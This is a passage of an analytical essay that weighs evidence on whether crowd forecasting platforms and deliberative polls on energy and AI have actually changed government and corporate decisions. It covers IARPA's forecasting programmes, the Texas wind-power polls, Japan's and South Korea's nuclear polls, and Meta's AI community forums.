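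IARPA also ran a forecasting tournament called ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation) from 2010 to 2015. Several research teams competed to get the best forecasts out of prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by training forecasters, having them work in teams and weighting their forecasts.

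The training taught people to watch for common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. To forecast whether a president will lose office this year, for example, a forecaster should first find out how often presidents in similar countries lose office in a given year, then adjust for what is unusual about this case. The project also found that people forecast better in teams. Its algorithm identified the most accurate forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, and gave their answers more weight. If three people put the chance of a ceasefire at 40%, 50% and 80%, the simple average is 57%. If the third person has a much better record and their forecast counts three times as much as each of the others, the combined forecast is 66%.

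### How accurate the forecasts were

Ordinary intelligence reports are hard to compare with the market because they seldom contain numbers. To make the comparison, Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 questions from finished reports and put them on the market. They then asked five analysts who had not worked on the reports to read them and estimate the probability that each report implied. They concluded that the market was more accurate, because its probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth, on a scale where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not.

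Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, replied that the comparison might say more about the five readers than about the reports. Each reader had to give a personal forecast first, then read the report, set the personal forecast aside and judge what the report implied. People are bad at setting aside an opinion they have just stated. Mandel reanalysed the data using Brier scores, on which lower is better:

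| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, updated for later information | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts at the end | 0.150 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the reports look almost worthless on this measure. But the readers' estimates of what the reports implied were strongly correlated with their own opinions, and the reports looked accurate when interpreted by readers who forecast well themselves. The five readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a different five could have given a different result. Working alone, the readers also did about as well as the market's whole crowd.

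The last row of the table suggests that the reports were useful after all. The readers' own forecasts improved considerably once they had read the reports, although some of the improvement may have come from later news. A report can help its reader forecast well even if nobody can extract a clear probability from it.

Mandel proposed a fairer trial, in which analysts working in the usual way and traders on the market would answer the same questions. He did not conclude that the reports were better than the market. Even if the traders did better, the wisdom of crowds might not be the reason. The market's traders had advantages that analysts who write reports usually lack. They chose their own questions, decided when to update their forecasts, and found out afterwards whether they had been right.

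Claims about the Good Judgment Project also need care. Ciocca and colleagues say that it beat the classified market by 25% to 30%, and others have turned this into a claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced that claim in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found an unpublished study with a difference of 35%, but the study had used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. A like-for-like comparison gave the amateurs an advantage of about 10%, which could have been due to chance.

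If these percentages are reductions in the Brier score, as they usually are, a 30% improvement would lower a market's score of 0.19 to about 0.13, and a 10% improvement would lower it to 0.17. The larger figure matters to an agency choosing between two complete systems, since a better way of combining forecasts is a real advantage. But that figure does not show that amateurs understand the world better than analysts with access to secrets.

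Access to secret information sometimes helps forecasters a lot. In early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did not put the risk above 50% until mid-February. But the IFP review credits a Metaculus user with one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19.

### What the agencies did with the forecasts

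One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. That is one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. This is one person's estimate, and some analysts may have checked the market and changed their minds without citing it. The tournament seems to have had even less effect on reports. Analysts received its training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use its forecasts in a finished report.

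The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research job. The funding ran out in 2020. Ciocca and colleagues compare this with what defence officials call the "valley of death", where a technology is too developed for the researchers to keep paying for it but not developed enough for anyone else to want it.

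Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why the agencies made so little use of the forecasts. The interviewees included regional analysts, military planners and at least one ambassador, and the median interviewee had worked in government for 12 years. The researchers sorted the answers by five possible obstacles, and could count one answer under several.

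Bureaucratic politics came up most often, in 15 of the 25 interviews. No office was responsible for getting forecasts into reports, and analysts gained nothing by using them. Some analysts and managers may have seen forecasting platforms as a threat because the platforms give junior and senior analysts' opinions equal weight and record who was wrong.

Fourteen people (56%) mentioned a lack of interest in probabilities. One argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The regulator in the earlier example is an exception, because approval stops being worthwhile at a risk between those two numbers. Nobody seems to have measured how many real decisions are like the regulator's.

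Twelve people (48%) thought that analysts and officials doubted the forecasts' accuracy or did not know about it. One interviewee, who had not used the platforms as an analyst, had assumed that the people making forecasts were bored and "did not have an actual job". Only two people (8%) said the platforms were hard to use, and only two (8%) said the platforms' methods were hard to understand or trust.

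These percentages are less reliable than they look. The first and third obstacles differ by only three people. The researchers found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, and some interviewees suggested others. They mainly asked how best to make future programmes permanent, so they had to infer from the advice what had gone wrong before. The low figure for difficulty may also reflect how few people tried to use a platform, since those who never tried would not have discovered that it was difficult.

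Ciocca and colleagues' interviews are not an independent check on Samotin and colleagues'. Both teams spoke to 25 people, Horowitz worked on both papers, and the same remark about sharing forecasts with allies appears in both almost word for word. The papers differ in emphasis, though. Ciocca and colleagues say nearly all their interviewees wanted analysts to explain any disagreement with a forecast. Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention the forecasts as well as explain disagreements, and 60% agreed. One opponent thought such a rule would teach analysts to treat compliance as a formality.

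Many interviewees believed that a senior "champion" could solve most of these problems. If an undersecretary asked to see the crowd's forecast, or if forecasts appeared in the president's daily briefing, analysts would have a reason to care about them. City employees in the US trials of reminder letters also thought that their leaders' priorities mattered more than stronger evidence. This fits the institutions view, but it does not explain why no champion appeared in ten years. Senior officials may have been unaware of what the forecasts offered, or they may have seen them and not found them useful.

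### A State Department office that listened

In one small case, the forecasters started with an office that had a decision to make. The United States had long paid for aircraft to spray Colombian coca crops, from which traffickers make cocaine. Colombia suspended the spraying in May 2015, citing fears that the herbicide caused cancer. The State Department's narcotics bureau then had to decide how much to invest in removing the plants by hand. Keeping money in reserve for spraying would make sense only if spraying was about to resume.

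The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had superforecasters estimate whether Colombia would allow spraying again before its president's term ended in August 2018. The center's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) reports that they thought it unlikely. The bureau already thought so and kept funding manual removal.

Richard Glenn, the official in charge, said the forecasts were useful but had limited effect because they agreed with the office's assessment. He said that if they had shown a high chance that spraying would resume, the bureau would probably have spent less on manual removal or chosen shorter programmes. As with the regulator's forecasts, asking for them was worthwhile only if there was a real chance that they would differ from the existing assessment. We have only Glenn's word for what the bureau would have done, and people tend to overestimate their openness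 to unwelcome news. But the bureau could have moved the money, which many offices are not free to do.

The narcotics bureau also found it hard to calculate which option was best, even with a precise probability. It could estimate the costs, but the benefits depended on how much cocaine each method would keep off the market, which nobody knew, and on how Congress and the White House would react. The regulator in the earlier example knew its payoffs in advance, but the bureau would have needed outside help to work out its own.

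### Government platforms since 2020

Britain launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. It is a prediction poll open to civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts, and it ranks forecasters by accuracy but offers no prizes. By April 2021 it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, and by November they had made 19,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a possible model for the United States.

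Britain clearly persuaded many officials to make forecasts, but the figures do not show that anyone used them. By the same measure, the American market looked even better, with ten times as many forecasts. Cosmic Bazaar, the British platform, may still have an advantage because its forecasters come from across the government, and some of them presumably work on the relevant policies. Those officials could learn from the platform without receiving a report. That would be a form of conceptual use, which is usually very hard to detect.

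The United States tried again with a public platform. It began at Georgetown University as Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland and became INFER in 2022. RAND, a policy research organisation, took it over in 2024. INFER's founders had hoped to add classified sites for government staff. The officials and experts whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

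At the end of 2024, RAND (2024) published an account of the programme's impact. The crowd had made forecasts on subjects including Russian disinformation in Germany, security in Africa and China's ability to make advanced chipmaking machines. RAND's researchers planned to use these in their own studies, and one said the chip forecasts would "help inform proposed policy actions". The account describes research that might later influence a decision, but no decision that had already changed. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the programme the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. That December, one of its staff taught a class called *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (2025) for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

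RAND has since closed the platform. Its archive contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, which makes it close in size to the classified market that ended in 2020. RAND researchers still argue for forecasting. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend fitting it into methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning, and stress that it would not replace them. Advocates made much the same argument in 2022.

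Commercial prediction markets have grown quickly. By October 2026, Americans had staked more than $1.4 billion on the midterm elections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* (2026). Officials can see the markets' prices for free, which weakens the case for a government platform on questions the public likes to bet on.

But on a public market, unlike the classified one, someone who bets on a secret raid warns the enemy as well as making the price more accurate. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that Congress and the federal regulator were considering tougher rules after people allegedly used inside knowledge to bet on military operations.

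### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Michael Story, a superforecaster who worked on the Good Judgment Project, thinks the forecasting community blames bureaucracy too readily. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Story says that leaders keen to set up a tournament often ask for advice, and that the advice is nearly always against it. Such projects cost at least six figures, most employees do not enjoy forecasting, and the forecasts tend to cover things the organisation cares less about.

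Tournament forecasts often don't tell governments what they need to know, mainly because the players want questions with clear rules. A good tournament question is whether North Korea will test, before a given date, a missile that flies more than 900 miles. A government wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea, or what it should do. The more clear-cut a tournament question is, the easier it is to score, but the less it usually helps to answer those questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* similarly criticises IARPA's tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and resolve over questions that were more relevant to policy.

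An official deciding on export controls for the chipmaking machines that RAND studied might ask whether tighter controls would slow China's chip industry by enough to justify the lost sales. No future event will settle this, because people will disagree about what counts as enough, and nobody will see how the industry would have developed under the other policy. Tournament organizers might therefore ask forecasters whether a Chinese company will deliver a lithography machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light to a customer before 1 January 2029. Anyone can check the answer, but it will be weak evidence of what the controls did. China might succeed because the controls pushed it to invest, or fail because the engineering is very difficult.

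A compromise is to ask two conditional questions: what will happen if the government tightens the controls, and what will happen if it does not. Suppose forecasters give the Chinese machine a 30% chance with tighter controls and a 50% chance without them. The organisers can score only one of these answers, since the government will either tighten the controls or leave them alone. The gap between the two may also be a misleading estimate of the policy's effect. If Washington is more likely to tighten controls when China is making fast progress, forecasters should take that into account, and the 30% will then partly reflect the progress that provoked the policy. From 2017 to 2021, IARPA ran a separate programme on forecasting what would have happened under other conditions, so it was aware of the difficulty.

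Replacing the real question with one that is easier to score can waste most of a forecast's value. The regulator in the earlier example wanted to know whether a technology was harmful, and the chance of harm was 30%. Suppose a tournament instead asks whether a foreign regulator will suspend the technology by December, and that foreign regulators suspend 50% of harmful technologies and 30% of safe ones. A suspension would then raise the chance of harm to about 42%, high enough to justify delay.

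A forecaster who always knew whether the suspension was coming would get a Brier score of 0, the best possible, but the forecasts would be worth only 9 to the regulator. The safety test that was right 80% of the time was worth 34, nearly four times as much. A safety test would have to be right only about 61% of the time to be worth as much as perfect forecasts of the suspension.

The trade-off is worse for some questions than for others. The question about spraying in Colombia was precise and had a deadline, yet it was close to what the narcotics bureau needed to know, because the bureau's choice depended mainly on what another government would do within three years. Questions about a rival's next move, the date of a product launch or the result of a vote can also be both precise and close to what the decision-maker needs to know, but questions about whether a technology is dangerous or whether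 a rule will work usually are not.

Researchers have suggested ways to choose better forecasting questions. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, from RAND and Metaculus, break scenarios down into the forces behind them and the early signs that they are coming true. They then turn the signs into questions, keep those with the highest value of information, and use the answers to revise the scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists wants the officials who will use the forecasts to help write the questions. Both ideas seem sensible, but they require busy officials to spend time on a forecast before knowing whether it will help.

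Story also objects that a platform that only answers questions will not warn anyone about a danger nobody has thought to ask about, however well the questions are worded. Story prefers to use tournaments to find good forecasters and then ask them for written briefings. Story works for an organisation that offers this kind of service, but the advice is consistent with what some officials have said. Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, reportedly found explanations of how the virus was spreading more useful than forecasts.

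### Has a forecast improved a decision?

None of these programmes has produced a public example of a decision that a crowd forecast clearly changed for the better. The Colombian forecasts came closest, but they supported what the bureau was already doing. Story says that superforecaster friends "weathered the pandemic well" by working out early what to expect from masks, vaccines and lockdowns. That is some evidence that forecasting skill helps people run their own lives. But they did not have to persuade a ministry, and most of their useful ideas came from outside the official platforms.

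CNAS's better examples of the general principle are forecasts of famine and disease, which it says already let aid organisations move supplies before a crisis peaks. These forecasts come largely from specialist warning systems, not tournaments. They go to organisations whose job is to send supplies and which, like the cities that already mailed a yearly letter, have a routine that new information can improve.

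Another CNAS example is less convincing. In Iraq, roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in lightly protected vehicles. CNAS argues that forecasts of a rise in such attacks could have persuaded the Pentagon to send armoured replacements sooner. But the Pentagon knew by 2003 that the vehicles were vulnerable, and it did not make replacing them a priority until 2007. It then delivered more than 10,000 replacements in less than a year. A forecast might have made the danger seem more urgent, but a lack of information was probably not the main cause of the four-year delay.

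The lack of a publicly known success is only weak evidence that forecasts never help. Much of this work is secret, a good decision may leave no trace, and the agencies do not seem to have kept systematic records of what officials did after reading a forecast. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that any new programme keep such records. Without them, outsiders could not distinguish a programme that improved one decision in fifty from one that improved none.

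Advocates sometimes fill this gap with calculations. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, has argued that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so improving the accuracy of forecasts about strategy by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions. Reducing the chance of starting a war that would waste $2 trillion by one percentage point is worth $20 billion, but a one-point gain in accuracy may not reduce that chance at all. Suppose leaders would call off a war only if they thought it had less than a 40% chance of success. Correcting their estimate from 70% to 60% would be a much larger improvement than the one Matheny describes, but they would still go to war, so it would save no money.

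## Do the judgements of informed citizens change policy?

A forecast can help a regulator judge how likely a technology is to cause harm, but not how much the public would mind that harm. The regulator in the earlier example, who faces a 30% risk, should approve the technology only if the harm counts for less than about 233, against a benefit of 100. A deliberative poll is one way to find out whether citizens would give the harm more weight than that once they understood the technology.

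### How a deliberative poll works

Organisers of deliberative polls start with a random sample. For a poll about Vermont's electricity in November 2007, interviewers rang random telephone numbers and asked for the adult whose birthday was most recent. They called up to seven times and accepted no substitutes. According to Luskin, Crow and colleagues, in *Report on the Deliberative Poll on “Vermont’s Energy Future”*, a local activist turned up claiming to have an invitation. The organisers sent the activist away because participants had to be chosen at random.

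In the first telephone call, the interviewer usually asks people what they want from a policy, which options they favour and what they know about the subject. The interviewer then invites them to a weekend of discussion. Many people would rather do something else, so the organisers pay them (between $150 and $200 in most of the Texas polls) and cover travel and hotels.

Before the weekend, participants receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each option. A committee of people with opposing interests writes or approves it. In Texas these committees included environmentalists, consumer groups, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial electricity users.

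At the event, the organisers randomly assign people to groups of about a dozen, each with a moderator who keeps anyone from dominating the discussion. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with differing views. In Vermont, the chair limited each panellist to about a minute per answer. The groups do not try to reach a consensus, and the Vermont moderators discouraged even a show of hands.

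Finally, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, alone. The result is the final spread of opinions and how much they have changed since the telephone call.

### Eight weekends in Texas

In the 1990s, each Texas electric company had a monopoly in its area and had to file regular plans for meeting future demand. The state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission, required the companies to take account of what customers wanted. They had tried focus groups, which were small and gave people little chance to learn anything, and public meetings, which mostly attracted people with a lot at stake. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission wanted the companies to consult a scientific sample of people who had first had a chance to become informed, and deliberative polls met both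 conditions.

Eight companies each held a deliberative poll, the first in Corpus Christi in the early summer of 1996 and the last in Dallas in October 1998. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes the results. For an average poll, the interviewers tried to reach 2,801 people, interviewed 1,161 and got 208 to attend. Fewer than 8% of the people selected therefore took part, which is a serious weakness in a method that depends on random sampling. But the participants' opinions were much like those of interviewees who stayed at home. The two groups differed detectably on 6% of the policy questions, about as many as expected by chance. The participants did know more about electricity to begin with.

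The share of factual questions that participants answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points, and by 13 to 37 points in individual polls. In Corpus Christi, the share who knew which source produced most of their electricity rose from 20% to 68%, but the share who knew how much of their bill paid for fuel fell from 22% to 14%.

Across the eight polls, the share of people willing to pay something extra each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) report in *Listening to Customers* that the polls' median amounts ranged from $1 to $5 beforehand and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. People who had first offered a lot tended to lower their figure, while those who had offered little or nothing tended to raise it.

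These are the best-known results, and they make the polls sound like a simple victory for wind and solar power. The first three polls had similar questions, which Luskin and colleagues combined into scales from 0 to 1. Some of the average scores before and after deliberation were:

| | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fossil fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
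| Use power more efficiently | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Use renewable energy | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Keep costs low | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

Support for renewable energy fell slightly from a very high level, and support for building fossil fuel plants rose. Support for efficiency rose most consistently. The organisers suggest that many people arrived thinking renewable energy could soon meet nearly all energy needs, then heard about its cost and reliability. They came to see it as one part of a mix that was worth paying a little for.

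In the four polls with a question on who should pay, many participants wanted all customers to share the cost, instead of leaving it to volunteers. Sharing makes each payment much smaller, since 25 cents a month from every customer raises as much as $5 a month from one customer in twenty.

### From the polls to the wind farms

The results reached people with authority because those people attended the polls. Utility managers watched, and members of the Public Utility Commission sat on most of the expert panels. The commission's chairman, Pat Wood, spoke at the first poll, in Corpus Christi. In *The Great Texas Wind Rush*, the journalists Galbraith and Price recount his exchange there with a man who wanted a Texas law to encourage renewable energy. Wood replied that the market would provide whatever customers demanded. The man slammed his hand on the podium, the audience growled, and Wood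 conceded that "we'll have to do something about it."

Wood had thought of wind power as something for Californians. He later said the change of opinion in Corpus Christi, a town that depends on petrochemicals, "really opened my eyes".

The companies then began including renewable energy in the plans they had to file, and charged all customers for it. When one of them later had to defend a charge of 25 to 50 cents a month for a new wind farm, it consulted the people who had attended its poll more than a year earlier. They said the plan was acceptable and that the company might do more.

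This case resembles that of the US city departments that adopted better wording for letters they already sent. The companies had to file a plan anyway, so they could use the poll results in it. The regulator would also notice if a company ignored its own customers. Since customers would pay for the wind farms, following the polls cost the companies little.

A 1999 Texas law opened the retail electricity market to competition and required the state to add 2,000 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2009. Texas had about 76,000 megawatts of total generating capacity at the time. Its wind capacity grew from 180 megawatts in 1999 to 1,096 by 2002, and by early 2008 it was the largest of any state.

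Luskin and colleagues say that companies made large investments in West Texas wind power as "a direct result" of the polls. Lehr and colleagues are more careful, saying it would be "disingenuous" to give the polls sole credit for the changes in law and regulation. Both teams include people who organised the polls, so an independent account is useful.

David Hurlbut, an economist on the commission's staff, worked on the rules that put the requirement into effect. Hurlbut (2008) writes in *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard* that the requirement would probably never have passed on its own. The state's leaders wanted competition in electricity, which consumer groups opposed, and needed as many allies as they could get. Adding a renewable energy goal won the support of the main environmental groups. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which sold about 23% of the state's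 electricity, got an exemption. But Hurlbut also says the leaders who negotiated the law gave the polls great weight.

Governor George W. Bush had already shown an interest in wind. He had told Wood to "get smart on wind", and a renewable energy trade group was praising his attitude in the spring of 1996, around the time of the first poll. Because his boss had just recommended wind power, Wood had a reason to find the public's enthusiasm convincing. Still, Wood says he remained doubtful after Bush's remark and changed his mind at the poll. His account is better evidence than most officials give about what influenced them, although it makes a good story and he told it years later.

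Industry also had commercial reasons to build renewable projects. Lehr and colleagues say the requirement was less controversial because bids for new renewable projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants when the legislature was debating it. *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* (McGrath, 2020) adds that equipment improved and that ranchers and oil producers realised they could make money from wind.

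The polls therefore probably helped bring about the first wind farms and the 1999 requirement, but they explain much less of what came later. Texas was on course to meet its 2009 target in 2005, which suggests that developers soon had reasons to build that did not depend on the law. In one part of West Texas they built nearly twice as much wind power as the power lines could carry, so in 2005 the legislature let the commission plan new lines in advance. Texas would probably have built a lot of wind power without the polls, though perhaps not as early. A comparison with other windy states that had no polls would help show how much the polls sped this up, but the organisers' accounts don't include one.

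### Vermont, Japan and South Korea

In Texas, a regulator was waiting for the poll results. Governments elsewhere have also asked for deliberative polls on energy, but their commitments to act on the results have varied.

Vermont's Department of Public Service commissioned its 2007 poll as public input, which left the state free to decide. Interviewers reached 750 people, and 146 completed all the surveys. After deliberating, 86% wanted to keep buying power from Hydro-Québec, the Canadian supplier, an increase of 20 points. They split 50% to 48% in favour of buying power from Vermont Yankee, the state's nuclear plant, and deliberation made no detectable difference. Ninety per cent said they would support a wind farm they could see from home.

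Vermont's utilities later signed a new long-term contract with Hydro-Québec, but they might well have done this without the poll. Vermont Yankee was more contentious, and the poll's participants split evenly on it, which gave politicians no guidance. In 2010, after a leak of radioactive tritium, the state senate voted against letting the plant run beyond 2012.

Japan held its poll in August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima disaster began. James Fishkin called it the first deliberative poll anywhere that a government had commissioned before a national decision, according to *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014). The government offered three options for nuclear power's share of the country's electricity in 2030: none, 15%, or 20% to 25%. It had made only a weak commitment to act on the public's views, saying it would use them as reference material.

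The organisers surveyed 6,849 people by telephone, and 285 of them came to Tokyo for two days of discussion. By the end, 47% supported having no nuclear power and 13% supported the option with the most nuclear power, as reported in *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. The title of another newspaper article from that month, *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*, suggests that officials had not expected this result. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda told four ministers to work out what problems a phase-out would cause and how to solve them.

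In September the government announced that it would aim to do without nuclear power during the 2030s, a later date than most participants had favoured, but the cabinet did not formally adopt the plan. Noda's party lost the election in December, and the next government dropped the goal. The poll may have pushed Noda towards a phase-out, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the coming election and the weekly protests against nuclear power, which drew tens of thousands of people.

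South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, made a much stronger commitment. He set up an independent commission to consult the public about two nuclear reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, and Aju Daily reports that he promised to respect whatever it recommended. Moon had promised voters in 2017 that he would cancel the reactors. When the government suspended the work, they were 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International.

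The commission had 20,006 people interviewed by telephone and invited 500 of them to deliberate. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) describes a month of reading, lectures and discussion, with briefing materials from organisations on both sides. In the final survey, 59.5% of the 471 remaining participants wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Jung's *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (2017) quotes the commission's head as saying that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds.

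Two days after the announcement, Moon accepted the result and asked those who had supported his pledge to do the same. He kept his wider policy of phasing out nuclear power, which most participants also supported.

This is the clearest case so far of a government acting on information against its stated preference. Moon's promise to follow the jury's decision partly explains the outcome, because an ordinary opinion poll would have had the same effect if he had promised to obey it. The interests view can also explain the outcome, since cancelling half-paid-for reactors would have been expensive and the jury gave Moon a respectable way out of his pledge to do so. But reports at the time described the result as a surprise, so he was taking a real risk if he wanted to cancel the reactors.

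The three governments also faced different kinds of choices. Moon could order work to resume at two construction sites, while Japan was setting a target 18 years away that several later governments would have to keep. Even a firm promise by Noda could not have bound his successor. A deliberative poll seems most likely to change policy when it concerns a specific choice that one person or office can make soon, and the decision-maker has said publicly what they will do with the result.

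### Does the discussion distort people's opinions?

Critics of deliberative polls worry that confident, educated people will dominate the groups and persuade the others. Moderators try to prevent this, and participants answer the final survey alone, so nobody has to defend their answers to the group. In Texas, Luskin and colleagues found that age, income, education, sex and similar characteristics explained at most about 7% of the variation in how much participants changed their views.

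That finding is less reassuring than it seems. To test for domination properly, researchers would need to check whether a group's average moves towards the views its better-off or better-educated members started with. There is some indirect evidence from one question in Texas. Educated participants were more willing to spread the cost of renewable energy over all customers, and Lehr and colleagues found that the link with education was stronger after deliberation than before. If educated people had dominated the discussions, the difference should have narrowed.

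Deliberation might also polarise participants. People who already agree tend to become more extreme when they talk to one another, so a group that leans slightly towards a policy might end up strongly in favour of it. Random assignment makes like-minded groups less likely. The averages that Luskin and colleagues published for the first three Texas polls allow a rough check. Polarisation would push each of the 32 summary scores towards the end of the scale it started nearer to. Thirteen scores moved that way and 19 moved the other way. For example, the score for renewable energy started high and fell, while the score for efficiency started fairly high and rose further.

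These are averages for whole polls, so small groups could have polarised in opposite directions without it showing. But America in One Room, a national event held in Dallas in 2019, had a similar result on more partisan subjects. Proposals from the far left and right mostly lost support, and McGrath notes that this happened among the people who might have been expected to like them.

The organisers' influence over the agenda is harder to rule out. They choose the options, the experts and the order of topics, and a charismatic speaker might sway a whole room. Opinions moved in much the same direction at all eight events in the Texas series, although 231 experts appeared and 141 appeared only once. This is good evidence that the shifts did not depend on particular speakers. Comparing the events reveals little about the effect of anything they had in common, including the general format and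 the way the organisers described the choices.

One result from Texas shows that the agenda matters. In the first three polls, hardly anyone discussed opening the electricity market to competition, but support for it fell anyway, from 0.58 to 0.38 in Shreveport. By the later polls, competition had become a political issue, and the briefings and experts dealt with it directly. Support then rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. A legislator who relied on the Shreveport figure would have been using an opinion people formed as a side effect of thinking about something else.

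It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributes. People may change their minds because of the briefing document, the experts, the other participants or the news. The Japanese organisers surveyed participants before the event, on arrival and afterwards, and support for giving up nuclear power had already risen by the time they arrived. It rose by about another 5 points during the event, according to Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options*. So reading and preparing seem to have changed some minds before any formal discussion, although participants were also seeing coverage of the protests.

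In Texas, the opinions of participants who knew more at the end had changed differently from those of the others on some subjects, such as importing power. But after accounting for starting opinions, Luskin and colleagues found no such difference on renewable energy or efficiency. This weakens the case that facts produced the changes that mattered most to policy. However, the questions tested only a few facts, and participants may have learned other, more relevant things.

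The Texas polls had no control group of similar people who answered the surveys but did not deliberate. Some more recent polls have had one. A control group removes the effect of the news, but it cannot separate the effect of reading from that of discussion. To do that, organisers would have to choose some people at random to receive only the briefing document. This would be worth doing because posting a document costs much less than hosting people in a hotel.

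The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects on different grounds, accusing deliberative polls of a form of usurpation. Participants change their views by deliberating, but the rest of the public has not deliberated, so a government that follows the participants may overrule what most citizens think. Fishkin and Siu (2025), in *Deliberative Polling® on Environmental Issues*, reply that the overruled opinions are often "phantom" ones, which people make up on the spot for a pollster.

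The reply is convincing for Texas, where few people had ever thought about how a utility should plan its power stations. It is less convincing for people who already care about a subject for good reasons. Some residents near the Shin Kori reactors were worried about earthquakes, and The Diplomat criticised the Korean process for giving their views too little consideration. A random national sample of 471 people will include very few who live beside any particular power station.

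### When is an informed opinion a better one?

Deliberative polls do better on process than on the other two standards for a good decision, because participants weigh objections, which few citizens do before answering an ordinary poll.

There is also fairly good evidence that participants' final opinions fit their own goals better. In Texas, their goals for the electricity system changed much less than their views on how to reach them. Most still wanted enough power for everyone, for example, but more wanted their utility to pursue efficiency first. Lehr and colleagues think this was because participants had learned that efficiency was cheap and easy to carry out. Someone who keeps the same goal and drops a mistaken belief about how to reach it has usually improved their opinion by their own standards. Low cost is an exception, because in several polls people came to care less about it. That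 is a change of goal, and no fact can show that the new goal is better.

The value of informed judgements depends on the briefing being right. Participants in 1996 learned that large-scale renewable energy would be very expensive, and many lowered its priority. Within about three years, companies were offering wind power at prices competitive with fossil fuels. The participants made reasonable use of what the experts knew, but in hindsight their less informed first answers do not look so bad.

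Nobody can judge from the results whether the Korean or Japanese participants chose well, because each country followed only one path. An informed public may also be wrong about technical questions, and there is no reason to trust its estimate of a reactor's safety over an engineer's. Its opinion is more useful on how much risk to accept for cheaper or more reliable electricity, because that choice depends on values, and engineers have no special authority over those.

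### Deliberative polls about AI

Since 2022, companies have sponsored most of the prominent deliberative polls on AI. Meta has run a series with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) also describes projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

Meta's forums take place online in groups of eight to ten, and software moderates them. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. A year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user.

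In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says that participants' views guided the notices it gives users about AI, its approach to what chatbots remember, and a decision to make AI agents more neutral by default. Meta also says that an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, played a direct role in "mute assist", a feature that automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces.

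If these accounts are accurate, the forums have changed real products, and most forecasting tournaments lack comparable evidence of influence. But Meta is the only source for the accounts, and a company can easily credit the public with a decision it would have made anyway. For example, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations to improve their answers, provided users knew about it. A company that wants to personalise its products would have welcomed this finding. The evidence would be more convincing if Meta named a profitable feature that it had dropped or delayed because a forum opposed it.

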